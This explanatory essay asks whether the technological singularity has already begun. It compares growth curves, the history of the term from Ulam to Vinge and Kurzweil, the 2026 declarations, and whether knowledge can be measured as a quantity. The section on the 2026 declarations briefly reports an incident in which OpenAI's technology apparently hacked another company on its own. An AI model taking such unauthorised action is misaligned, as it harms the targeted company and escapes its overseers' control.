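# Has the singularity already begun? Scientific acceleration since the nineteenth century and how to measure it

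## The claim and the arithmetic of growth

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast that people can no longer follow it or foresee what comes next. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term, and most writers since have placed the event in the future and tied it to machines more intelligent than their makers. A smaller number think it has already begun. They point out that science and technology have been speeding up since the nineteenth century, and they consider this acceleration to be the singularity, or at least its beginning.

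Writers who think the singularity has already begun disagree about whether it is still going on. David Perell's essay *The Singularity is Here* treats it as still under way, though it dates the start to both the Industrial Revolution and the end of the sixteenth century. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes the singularity as continuing a rise in complexity and capability that has been especially clear since industrialisation. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson writes in *the singularity* that it is over, and that the curve rose steeply around 1900 and has since flattened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), dates its end to 1918.

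A newer group puts the start in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund that convincing evidence of a beginning had arrived that year, in a speech he printed in *Import AI 477* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that by December he had moved back to "on the eve". It adds that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, which may explain why his position changed within months.

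The historical version of the claim rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Knowledge is a quantity, so one can compare its size at different dates.
2. That quantity has grown with acceleration since the nineteenth century.
3. Acceleration of that kind is a singularity, or the start of one.

Each premise can fail on its own. The argument also works only if "acceleration" means the same thing in the second and third premises. Evidence of mild acceleration does not support the claim of a singularity if that claim depends on a much stronger kind.

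### Stock, speed and growth rate

The stock of knowledge is everything known at a given date, and we assume for now that it is a quantity. The speed of progress is how much people add to the stock in a year. The growth rate is that addition as a share of the existing stock.

Speed and growth rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a library starts with 1,000 books and buys 50 in its first year, 51 in the next, and so on. After a century it holds 10,950 books and buys 150 a year. Its speed has tripled, but its growth rate has dropped from 5% to under 1.4%. It is therefore accurate to say that the collection is growing faster than ever, if growth means books added per year, or that its growth has slowed by almost three quarters, if growth means the percentage increase.

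So acceleration has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, the speed rises, so each year adds more than the year before. In the strong sense, the growth rate rises, so the stock takes less and less time to double. Any growing stock that accelerates in the strong sense also accelerates in the weak one, but a stock can accelerate in only the weak sense, as in the library example.

Doubling times are easier to picture than percentage growth rates. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that a bank balance growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23. The doubling time stays the same as long as the percentage does, however large the sums become.

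### Four curves

Most of the dispute is about four shapes of growth. In the formulas below, S is the stock and t is the date in years. The other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Speed | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | S = S₀ + bt | constant | falls |
| Exponential | S = S₀e^(gt) | rises | constant, at g |
| Hyperbolic | S = C / (T − t) | rises | rises, as 1 / (T − t) |
| Logistic | S = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − m))) | rises until date m, then falls | falls throughout |

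A stock that grows exponentially eventually exceeds any finite size but never becomes infinite, whereas one that grows hyperbolically becomes infinite at a specific date, T, called a finite-time singularity. The hyperbolic stock's doubling time is always half the time remaining until T, so an unlimited number of doublings fit in before that date. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must stop describing the stock at T or, more probably, some time before it.

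The logistic curve has a ceiling M because growth in each period is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains (Modis 2012, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). Early on, almost everything remains, so the curve is practically exponential. Near the ceiling, hardly anything remains, so growth slows toward zero.

The first three all follow one equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the stock and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The exponent r measures how strongly the existing stock helps people add more. If r is 0, it does not help, and growth is linear. If r is 1, doubling the stock doubles the speed, which is exponential growth. If r is 2, doubling the stock quadruples the speed, which produces the hyperbola in the table. With any r above 1, the stock reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists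 call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires r to equal exactly 1.

Even the strong sense of acceleration, a rising growth rate, does not guarantee a finite-time singularity unless the rate rises fast enough. This matters for the third premise. If the speed is proportional to A log A, for example, the growth rate rises forever, but the stock is finite at every date. This is doubly exponential growth, the pattern the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought he saw in long-run data.

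Felten doubted that anything grows that way, and wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world outpaces an exponential over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments under the post that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950 and that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely. Christiano has the stronger argument about the distant past. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, a paper of 2000, likewise found that both population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, on a trend that would reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. The paper interprets that date as the sign of a change to some new kind of behaviour, and suggests that humanity may already have entered the transition.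 This is about the closest the mathematics comes to a singularity already under way. But these series measure population and output, and extending the result to knowledge requires a separate argument.

### One history, several curves

Suppose the stock of knowledge, measured in imaginary units, stood at 100 in 1826 and stands at 500 in 2026. Three curves pass through both points: a linear one that adds 2 units every year, an exponential one that grows by about 0.8% a year, and a hyperbolic one that becomes infinite in 2076.

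| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1926 | 300 | 224 | 167 |
| 2026 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2046 | 540 | 587 | 833 |

The claim that knowledge has grown fivefold in two hundred years is true of all three histories. The linear history has no acceleration in either sense, and its growth rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. The exponential history has only the weak kind of acceleration. In the hyperbolic history, the growth rate rises from 0.4% to 2%. By 2026 the linear stock is gaining 2 units a year, the exponential about 4 and the hyperbolic 10, so the forecasts for 2046 diverge quickly. These forecasts depend almost entirely on the shape of the growth curve, which can't be determined from the endpoints alone.

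Looking at the middle of the record helps to distinguish the three histories, because in 1926 each stock differs from the next by a factor of about 1.34. But an estimate for 1926 that is a third too high would make the exponential history look linear, and nobody has measured the knowledge of that year to within a third.

Smaller differences in shape are even harder to detect. If r is 1.1 instead of 1 in the equation above, the curve fitted to the same endpoints passes through 216 in 1926, where the exponential passes through 224, and reaches 596 in 2046, against 587. No historical data could distinguish the two curves, even though only the first becomes infinite, around the year 3171. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a version of this problem for AI progress, namely how early an observer could tell real acceleration from steady exponential growth. The paper opens with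 the best-known example of a growth curve that becomes infinite at a specific date, the hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 to two millennia of world population.

A logistic curve can also be mistaken for steady growth. One with a ceiling of 600 and a midpoint in 1926 passes through the same three points as the straight line: 100 in 1826, 300 in 1926 and 500 in 2026. But its speed has been falling since 1926, and by 2126 it would reach only 577, compared with 700 for the line.

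More often people confuse the logistic with the exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15%, enough in his judgement to tell them apart, only when the logistic has reached about 13% of its ceiling. In his historical example, the total amount of oil extracted in the United States, an exponential fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does, and the two diverge only afterwards. A ceiling seven times higher than the present level would therefore be hardly detectable in a record that looks exponential.

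Modis goes further and holds that every natural exponential turns out to be an S-curve. That may be right in the very long run, but it is not much use without knowing the height of the ceiling, which is hard to guess. He estimated that internet use in the United States had already reached its limit at 72% of the population. Well over nine in ten Americans now use it, which shows that a flattening curve can also be a pause.

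### Why an exponential has no knee

Much of the feeling that something started at a particular moment comes from graphs. The line runs flat along the bottom for a long time, then bends and rises steeply, and the bend, which people call the knee of the curve, looks like an event.

*J curve*, a teaching page from Portland State University, shows that a constant growth rate is enough to produce a J-shaped curve. It uses an imaginary population of 10,000 that grows by 0.22% a year for 6,000 years. The population multiplies by nine every millennium, reaching 599 million in year 5000 and 5.4 billion in year 6000. On an ordinary graph, nearly 90% of the climb falls in the last sixth of the width, so the population seems to grow slowly for five thousand years and then explode. A graph drawn in year 5000 would have shown the same apparent explosion a thousand years earlier.

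The bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Modis points out that enlarging the scale moves the apparent bend towards the future, and shrinking it moves the bend into the past. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upwards stand for equal multiplications, an exponential is a straight line. The writer Kevin Kelly applies this to the singularity in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argues that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted progress in 1800, his graph too would have shown the singularity happening right then.

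Kelly's objection is a good one, but it applies only to exponentials. The date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite doesn't depend on where the graph's axis ends. In the example above, it is 2076 whether the graph stops in 1900 or in 2050. If the data really were hyperbolic, "always near" would be false.

A hyperbola has no starting point. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point about population, whose growth rate rises smoothly the whole way, with no date at which slow growth gives way to fast. This is a problem for a claim about acceleration "since the nineteenth century", because neither a pure exponential nor a pure hyperbola singles out that century. To show that something began then, one needs a structural break, a date at which the series switches from one steady growth rate to another. On a logarithmic axis, such a break appears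 as a corner between two straight lines, and no choice of scale removes it. A break would also fit the view that the singularity is finished, since a single jump in the growth rate has a beginning and an end, but growth after the jump would only be exponential again.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Saying that people know more now than in 1826 requires only a ranking, but the first premise is about speed, which requires a unit that is worth the same in both centuries. A growth rate also requires a true zero, because a percentage is a share of everything already there. If the exponential stock in the table left out 400 units of older knowledge, such as farming and craft lore, adding them back at every date would leave each year's additions unchanged. But the constant 0.8% growth rate would become one that climbs from 0.16% to 0.45%, so the choice of what to include would be enough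 to produce strong acceleration. How much any of the later figures can mean therefore depends on whether knowledge has a size at all, and in what units.

Counts of papers, patents and scientists, lists of great discoveries, and records of income and productivity all bear on the second premise. They are proxies for knowledge, and each supports the argument only to the extent that it tracks the actual stock of knowledge. It also matters whether a series measures effort or results. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear even though the number of people working on it has grown exponentially. If he is right, rapid growth in the number of scientists does not show that the growth of knowledge is accelerating.

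Evidence on how much effort each discovery takes bears less directly on the second premise. It concerns r, the feedback term in the equation, which describes whether a larger stock makes the next addition easier or harder. Rising effort per discovery makes self-reinforcing growth less plausible, but it doesn't show that progress has slowed, since more researchers may have made up the difference. Clark's evidence, which consists of results from research by machines, bears on whether the old curve still applies, whatever its shape, and not on what happened between 1826 and 2020.

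No data series can establish the third premise by itself. If a singularity means a date at which a quantity becomes infinite, the claim requires hyperbolic growth or something like it, and weak acceleration is not enough. But Kurzweil (2006) rejected that reading in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which it is difficult to see from outside, and that densities there are not infinite.

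## What "singularity" means and whether one can already have begun

Writers have used "singularity" to mean four things: a date at which a quantity becomes infinite, a horizon past which nobody can predict what happens (Kurzweil's event horizon), a change in human life so deep that the old way of living ends, and the arrival of an intelligence greater than any human's. The nineteenth century is a plausible starting date for the horizon and the change in human life, but not for the infinity or the greater intelligence, the two senses that lead people to expect runaway progress.

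### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Most writers trace the word to an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people lived, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam summarised the conversation without quotation marks, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word.

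The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann worked on the theory of computing in his last years. It also places the singularity in the future and treats the acceleration already happening in the 1950s as only an approach to it. Someone who dates the singularity to 1850 can use the word in von Neumann's sense but has to disagree with him about the date.

The idea of the thinking machine came from the statistician I. J. Good, who did not call its consequences a singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought people would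 probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the whole concept, which is fair only if a singularity requires superhuman intelligence.

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, insisted that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. He quoted both Ulam and Good, and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He listed four ways it might come about: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the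 human mind. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

This is a serious objection to any nineteenth-century date, because nobody had built a superhuman mind by then. The usual reply is that von Neumann's sense of the word is older and did not require one. I. J. Good and Vinge do not have sole claim to the word, so the reply justifies using it for ordinary progress. But it gives no reason to expect from ordinary progress what Vinge expected from superhuman minds.

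### A date at infinity

If "singularity" means the date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity, it can't have begun in 1850, because it is a point in time and not a period. The curve leading up to that date has no starting point either.

Critics often attribute this sense to Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the name as the point where a function, in this case the rate of progress, breaks down, usually by shooting off toward infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil does mention infinity when he explains the history of the word, but he then writes that growth rates stay finite, "albeit extraordinarily large", and that progress will only look infinitely fast to people with our present abilities.

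Kurzweil bases his law of accelerating returns on feedback. He argues that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, and because its success attracts more resources. Progress from any single method follows an S-curve and levels off, but then another method replaces it. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

Kurzweil gives a mathematical model for computing, in which W is knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, which is the equation of the previous section with r equal to 1. The model produces exponential growth because Kurzweil assumed this value of r, the only one that produces it.

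That was too slow for his data, in which the doubling time of computing power per dollar fell from three years early in the twentieth century to one year at its end. He therefore let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, which gives dW/dt = kNW. The solution to this equation is doubly exponential. Kurzweil's printed solution is wrong because it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly, but the curve he fits to the data is doubly exponential. On that curve, the doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, and computing power is finite at every date.

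Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the speed of the year 2000. He assumes that the speed doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end gives 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + … + 10 × 1,024 = 20,460 years. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800, which is close enough for a claim of this kind. The bigger difficulty is that a "year of progress" has to be a fixed amount of something, but Kurzweil measures overall progress by how quickly one major method or way of thinking replaces another, and that depends on which replacements one counts as major.

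He also writes that more technological change happened in the nineteenth century than in the nine centuries before it, and more in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in the whole of the nineteenth. Even if both claims are true, they are evidence for acceleration only in the weak sense, because a plain exponential whose rate of change doubles every twenty years would satisfy them.

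### A horizon for prediction

Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice a point beyond which they couldn't predict the future. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" only a short way ahead.

People in every period have had some horizon, so the singularity can have begun only if that horizon has moved closer. There is a decent argument that it has. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, writes that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. A farmer in 1500 could have predicted that his great-grandchildren would work with roughly his tools, and in most places he would have been right. The same prediction in 1850 would have been badly wrong in Britain or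 the United States.

That is a real loss of predictability, and it occurred in the nineteenth century, though it is milder than the one Vinge had in mind. Nobody in 1850 could have described an airliner, but someone from that time could have learned in an afternoon what one was for. Vinge expected the future to be opaque because minds greater than ours would shape it, and he compared the gap between those minds and ours to the one between humans and the lower animals.

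Kurzweil uses the metaphor, but his view fits this sense awkwardly because he believes we can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. His law is also a long-range forecast. In 2001 he predicted that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. If technology follows such a smooth curve, we can still predict at least the totals.

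A surprise on one question doesn't prove much either. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. That nine-year error is good evidence that they had underrated AI, but it doesn't tell us how far ahead anyone can foresee ordinary life.

### Shalizi's checklist

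The best-known case for a singularity in the past is half a page long, and its author calls it a "semi-crank pet notion". In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and ticks off six features that people expect of the future one:

1. Technology grew exponentially and yet so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it far.
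2. Human life changed massively and disorientingly, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation.
3. Age-old constraints of space and time disappeared.
4. People embraced a fusion of humanity and machines.
5. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people appeared, namely the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy.
6. Those systems expanded relentlessly and drew in more and more of the world.

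Shalizi gives no figures. The first item on his list is the horizon sense, which requires only exponential growth. The next three describe a transformation of life, and his case for these is strong. Railways and telegraphs made distance matter less, roughly as futurists expect later machines to do, and factory workers did adapt their bodies and hours to engines.

The last two items are the most interesting because they offer a substitute for superhuman intelligence. A market processes more information than any trader could, and no clerk understands the whole of a ministry. But Shalizi concedes that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". They also don't meet I. J. Good's definition. A grain market can find a price for wheat, but it can't prove a theorem or design a better market, so having one doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

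Vinge's account is slightly more compatible with a singularity that has already begun. He counted networks together with their users as a possible superhuman entity, and he thought any improvement in our access to information was in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. By that standard, the telegraph was such an increase. But he was describing ways to reach the singularity, and he still required that they produce something plainly more intelligent than people.

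The end date is harder to defend than the beginning. Shalizi says the singularity was over by the end of 1918 but does not explain why. Markets and bureaucracies kept expanding long afterwards, so his sixth item was still true decades later.

### Flattening or continuing

Bisson puts the steepest part of the curve at about the point where Shalizi ends it. In an editorial for the magazine Postscripts, he starts the curve five hundred years ago with print and the European discovery of the Americas. It steepens slowly until the 1850s and rises sharply at the turn of the twentieth century. His evidence is the life of his mother, who was born in a small town in western Kentucky, where the nearest city was an overnight trip by steamboat and music at home meant a piano and sheet music. Her life later included a recording of Caruso, the telephone, Roosevelt on the radio, a car that put the city an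 hour away, television, a three-hour flight to her son's wedding in New York and, two weeks before she died, a phone call from her daughter in Thailand.

According to Bisson, everything since then has been refinement. The moon rocket was implicit in the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the iPod in the wind-up gramophone. This is fun to read but a little too easy, because with enough hindsight one can find almost any invention in an earlier one, including the gramophone in the music box.

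In *The Singularity is Here*, Perell takes a dictionary definition of the singularity that mentions both AI and "dramatic and irreversible change", removes the AI, and concludes that what remains has already happened. The mechanism he proposes is based on the cost of moving goods over land. Cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets encourage invention, and invention makes transport cheaper. He borrows a rule from the writer Nick Szabo that the potential value of a transport network varies with the inverse fourth power of its costs, so halving the costs multiplies the potential value by sixteen. Szabo thinks the exponent of four is usually too high.

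Perell says this singularity is still going on, in the sense that nobody can opt out of cars, computers or nuclear weapons. He concedes in a footnote, however, that it followed an S-curve and that growth began to slow in the 1970s. He and Bisson therefore describe much the same curve, but they disagree about whether a singularity that has slowed and can't be undone is over.

DeLong agrees with Shalizi but dates the singularity differently. He calls 1776 to 1914 the real singularity in human history, then describes two stages, one from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns. He sees the change in people's daily work. Farming, herding, spinning and digging once occupied nearly everyone, but in the richest societies they now occupy a small and shrinking minority. He considers the change unfinished. In 2013, only a tenth of the world's population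 lived in countries where income per person exceeded $20,000 a year.

### Two lifetimes, the printing press and farming

Someone who lived in an American city from 1870 to 1940 grew up with oil lamps, horses and steam trains, and lived to see electric lights, cars, radios, telephones and airliners. Someone who lived there from 1950 to 2020 started with all of those and gained computers, mobile phones, the internet and much better medicine. If the singularity is a transformation of daily life, most people would say the first person lived through more of it.

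Kurzweil's law implies the opposite by a wide margin. The later life starts eighty years after the earlier one, so if the speed of progress doubles every decade, the later life contains 256 times as much progress. Kurzweil thinks doubling was slower in the past, but even at one doubling every twenty years the ratio is 16. Either the law is wrong about these two lives, or the amount of technical progress is a poor guide to how much life changes. The second is quite possible, since electric light changes an unlit house far more than a better lamp changes a lit one, even if the better lamp is much more advanced. But in that case, the upheaval of 1900 is not evidence that knowledge was growing unusually fast.

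The ranking also depends on the country. A child born in a South Korean village in 1950 went on to see most of the changes the American saw between 1870 and 1940, as well as the arrival of computers. If the singularity means superhuman intelligence, the later lifetime comes closer to it in every country, because it at least included machines that beat people at arithmetic and chess.

The printing press makes it harder to date the start of the singularity to the nineteenth century. It transformed religion, science and government in ways nobody in 1450 could have foreseen, and it greatly improved access to information, which is what Vinge meant by amplifying intelligence. Bisson accepts this and starts his curve with the printing press. Kevin Kelly, in his essay on The Technium, goes back further and calls language "a singularity of sorts, as was writing".

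Farming is an even harder case. By DeLong's criterion of what people do all day, it changed life at least as much as industry did, since it created the way of life that industry ended. But it took thousands of years to spread, so hardly anyone who lived through it would have noticed.

The definition can be repaired by adding a time limit, so that a singularity is a change so great that a person's world becomes unrecognisable within a single lifetime. This excludes farming. It probably excludes the printing press too, because a villager of 1520 still ploughed, travelled and fell ill much as a villager of 1450 had. The decades around 1900 in the richest countries still qualify. This seems to be the best version of the claim that a singularity started in the nineteenth century. It doesn't require anything to become infinite or machines to have minds, and the example of Bisson's mother gives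 it reasonable support. But it describes an episode that countries pass through at different times, and in which change slows once technologies such as lighting are in place.

### The declarations of 2026

The people who announced a singularity in 2026 meant something else by the word. Elon Musk wrote on 22 November that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item reposted on a forum (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*). He also used the words "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in self-driving car software, so his threshold may not be very strict.

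*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that AI now produces new knowledge, as a run of mathematical proofs that November showed, and that some of this knowledge goes into building better AI. "That loop is what the word Singularity was always about," Bauschard writes. This is historically wrong, because the idea of the loop comes from I. J. Good and isn't in Ulam's sentence. It is still a clear definition, and it makes the two-century trend irrelevant. Bauschard gives most weight to the three months between a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August and the full proof in November.

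The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember that proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Overtaking humans in mathematics meets only part of I. J. Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity.

None of this supports the claim that the singularity began in the nineteenth century. Someone who dates the start to 2026 because machines have begun to improve machines implies that it did not start in 1850, as does Jack Clark's speech to the economists. If these writers are right, the singularity is a departure from the old trend.

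Altman's statements also show how loosely people date the event. He had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". ABC News reported that his July 2026 announcement came days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. By the December interview he had retreated to "on the eve", and Sanders reports that he wanted governments to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people could keep understanding and forecasting events. That request makes sense only if we have not yet passed the event horizon.

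Kelly argues that on an exponential curve the singularity looks near at every date. He makes this point with his Franklin example and illustrates it with a drawing by Philip Winston in which the curve becomes vertical thirty years from now. Extending the graph by ten years makes that vertical stretch look flat, and a new one appears at the edge. Kelly therefore considers the singularity an illusion that moves with the observer.

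In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he argued that the consequences of growth differ along the curve. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape but the world changed. This is a good answer because it defines the threshold by the effects of growth, but it also means that the curve's shape cannot date the singularity. Anyone proposing a date has to say which level of which technology matters and why, and railways, radio and the internet each crossed such a level at a different time.

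Kelly gives more weight to another argument, that people inside such a transition can't perceive it, just as the first people to speak would not have noticed that they were talking. If so, the declarations of 2026 are worthless as evidence, and only a verdict made afterwards, like Shalizi's, could count. But the nineteenth century is a counterexample. Marx and Engels were in the middle of the change they were describing when they wrote in 1848 that all that is solid melts into air, a line Bisson echoes.

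### Whether a sense that fits 1850 predicts anything

Vinge expected a singularity in his sense by 2030, but he also described what would happen if it never came. Hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. If the singularity were approaching, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster.

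The transformation sense is much easier to defend, because the transformation has already happened. Its supporters mostly predict a slowdown. When DeLong reissued his post, he added that we may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. Bisson made the bolder claim that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, is hard to reconcile with that claim.

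So the writers who make the best case for a past singularity give little support to the view that progress has been accelerating ever since. The claim that the singularity has "already begun" tends to combine two senses of the word: a transformation of human life and the runaway that Vinge expected. Railways and telegraphs show that the transformation happened, but they are no evidence of a runaway.

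## Whether knowledge can be measured as a quantity

Anyone who says that knowledge has been accelerating has to compare amounts of it at different dates, and so has to know what is being measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) surveys the four main answers from philosophers of science.

Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. In his view, a belief must be both true and justified to count, so a lucky guess adds nothing. Karl Popper, and later Ilkka Niiniluoto, thought science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth, even if they are all false. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan judged progress by the problems science solves. Laudan scored a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates. Finnur Dellsén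 says science progresses by increasing understanding, which he first described as grasping how to explain and predict some part of the world correctly.

These may sound like four names for the same thing, but they give different results in awkward cases.

### A refuted theory, a unification and a coin toss

Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre but kept circular orbits, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a theory of gravity that Einstein later corrected. Nearly everyone calls this progress, but a tally of known truths would leave out most of these theories, because they are false and nobody can know something false. Bird answers that if a theory is approximately true, then the statement "approximately, this theory" is simply true, and people can know it. This works fairly well for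 Newton's theory but badly for Ptolemy's, which astronomers dropped altogether. Even for Newton's theory, his contemporaries couldn't have said how large the margin of error needed to be.

The closeness-to-truth account fits the same history easily, because each theory can be false and still less wrong than the one before. The problem-solving account fits it too, but Bird points out that it would also count false solutions to false problems as progress. He gives the example of Nicole Oresme, who believed in the fourteenth century that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A new theory can also abandon problems that the old one had solved, which philosophers call a Kuhn-loss.

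Newton derived close approximations of Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's laws of falling bodies from a single theory. Someone who measured knowledge by counting fundamental laws would conclude that Newton had reduced it. In 1939 the Finnish philosopher Eino Kaila proposed dividing a theory's explanatory power by its structural complexity. On that measure, science can advance by simplifying its theories.

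Dellsén's account fits this case best, since Newton improved people's understanding of why planets and apples move as they do. Dellsén argues that judging progress by closeness to truth misses this achievement, because explaining one accepted theory by another makes neither truer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Newton answered the further question of which theory would explain Kepler's laws. This is reasonable, but it makes the size of the advance depend on how many questions one chooses to list.

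Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten thousand times and writes down the results. Each entry is true and well justified, so on Bird's account science seems to have gained ten thousand pieces of knowledge. Dellsén denies that recording random outcomes is progress, because they explain nothing. Bird objects that a catalogue of stars explains nothing either, yet astronomers are right to value it. I don't expect a definition to settle this. Other researchers constantly use star positions but never need the coin tosses, so the two kinds of fact deserve different weights.

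### Why the weights matter

All four accounts need weights of this kind to assign a size to knowledge. Laudan's formula, for example, does not determine whether Newtonian mechanics' prediction of the orbit of Mars counts as one solved problem or infinitely many, one for each moment at which someone might ask where Mars is.

Closeness to truth is the measure of knowledge that comes nearest to giving a number. Niiniluoto's score for a theory starts at 1 and subtracts two penalties. The first, with weight a, is for the distance between the truth and the nearest possibility the theory allows. The second, with weight b, is for all the false possibilities the theory allows.

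Suppose the question is how many planets orbit the Sun, the possible answers run from 1 to 20, and the correct answer is 8. One astronomer answers "9", and another answers "8 or 20". If the weights a and b are both 0.5, "9" scores 0.97 and "8 or 20" scores 0.94. If a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, "9" scores 0.96 and "8 or 20" scores 0.97. The second answer now ranks higher, and no fact about the planets determines which weights to use.

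The score has two other properties that make it an odd measure of a stock. First, adding a truth can lower it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that a number is 9 or 20, when it is actually 8. They then learn, correctly, that it is 8 or 20. Combining the two beliefs leaves only 20, which is further from the truth than their original belief. Second, the score can't exceed 1, so progress on any fixed question must eventually slow down. Lasting acceleration could come only from new questions, which someone would then have to count and weigh.

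On all four accounts, physics in 2026 is ahead of physics in 1826. The accounts can be used to rank the state of knowledge at different dates, at least when the dates are that far apart, but none provides a unit of knowledge. Counting publications doesn't provide one either, because the count ignores their content and includes those that misled a field.

### Ranks, differences and ratios

Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which. On the Mohs scale quartz is 7 and diamond is 10, but the numbers only record an order, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Temperature in degrees Celsius carries more information, because a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five anywhere on the scale. Length carries even more, because it has a true zero.

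| Scale | Example | What it allows one to say about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal: order only | Scratch hardness | People know more now than in 1826 |
| Interval: differences are comparable | Degrees Celsius | The speed of progress has doubled |
| Ratio: differences are comparable and zero is real | Length | The growth rate has doubled |

If amounts of knowledge can only be ranked, "twice as fast" has no meaning. Suppose we compare the stock of knowledge at four dates, fifty years apart, and it is larger each time. We could number the four amounts 1, 2, 3, 4; or 1, 2, 4, 8; or 1, 10, 15, 17. All three sets of numbers record the same ranking, but the first shows steady progress, the second acceleration and the third a slowdown.

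The most important relabelling here is the logarithm, because it turns an exponential curve into a straight line. The imaginary exponential history from the first section gained 124 units in its first century and 276 in its second. The base-10 logarithms of its stock in 1826, 1926 and 2026 are 2, 2.35 and 2.70, a gain of 0.35 in each century. Two people who agree about every event in this history can therefore differ over whether to call it accelerating or steady, depending on which scale they use.

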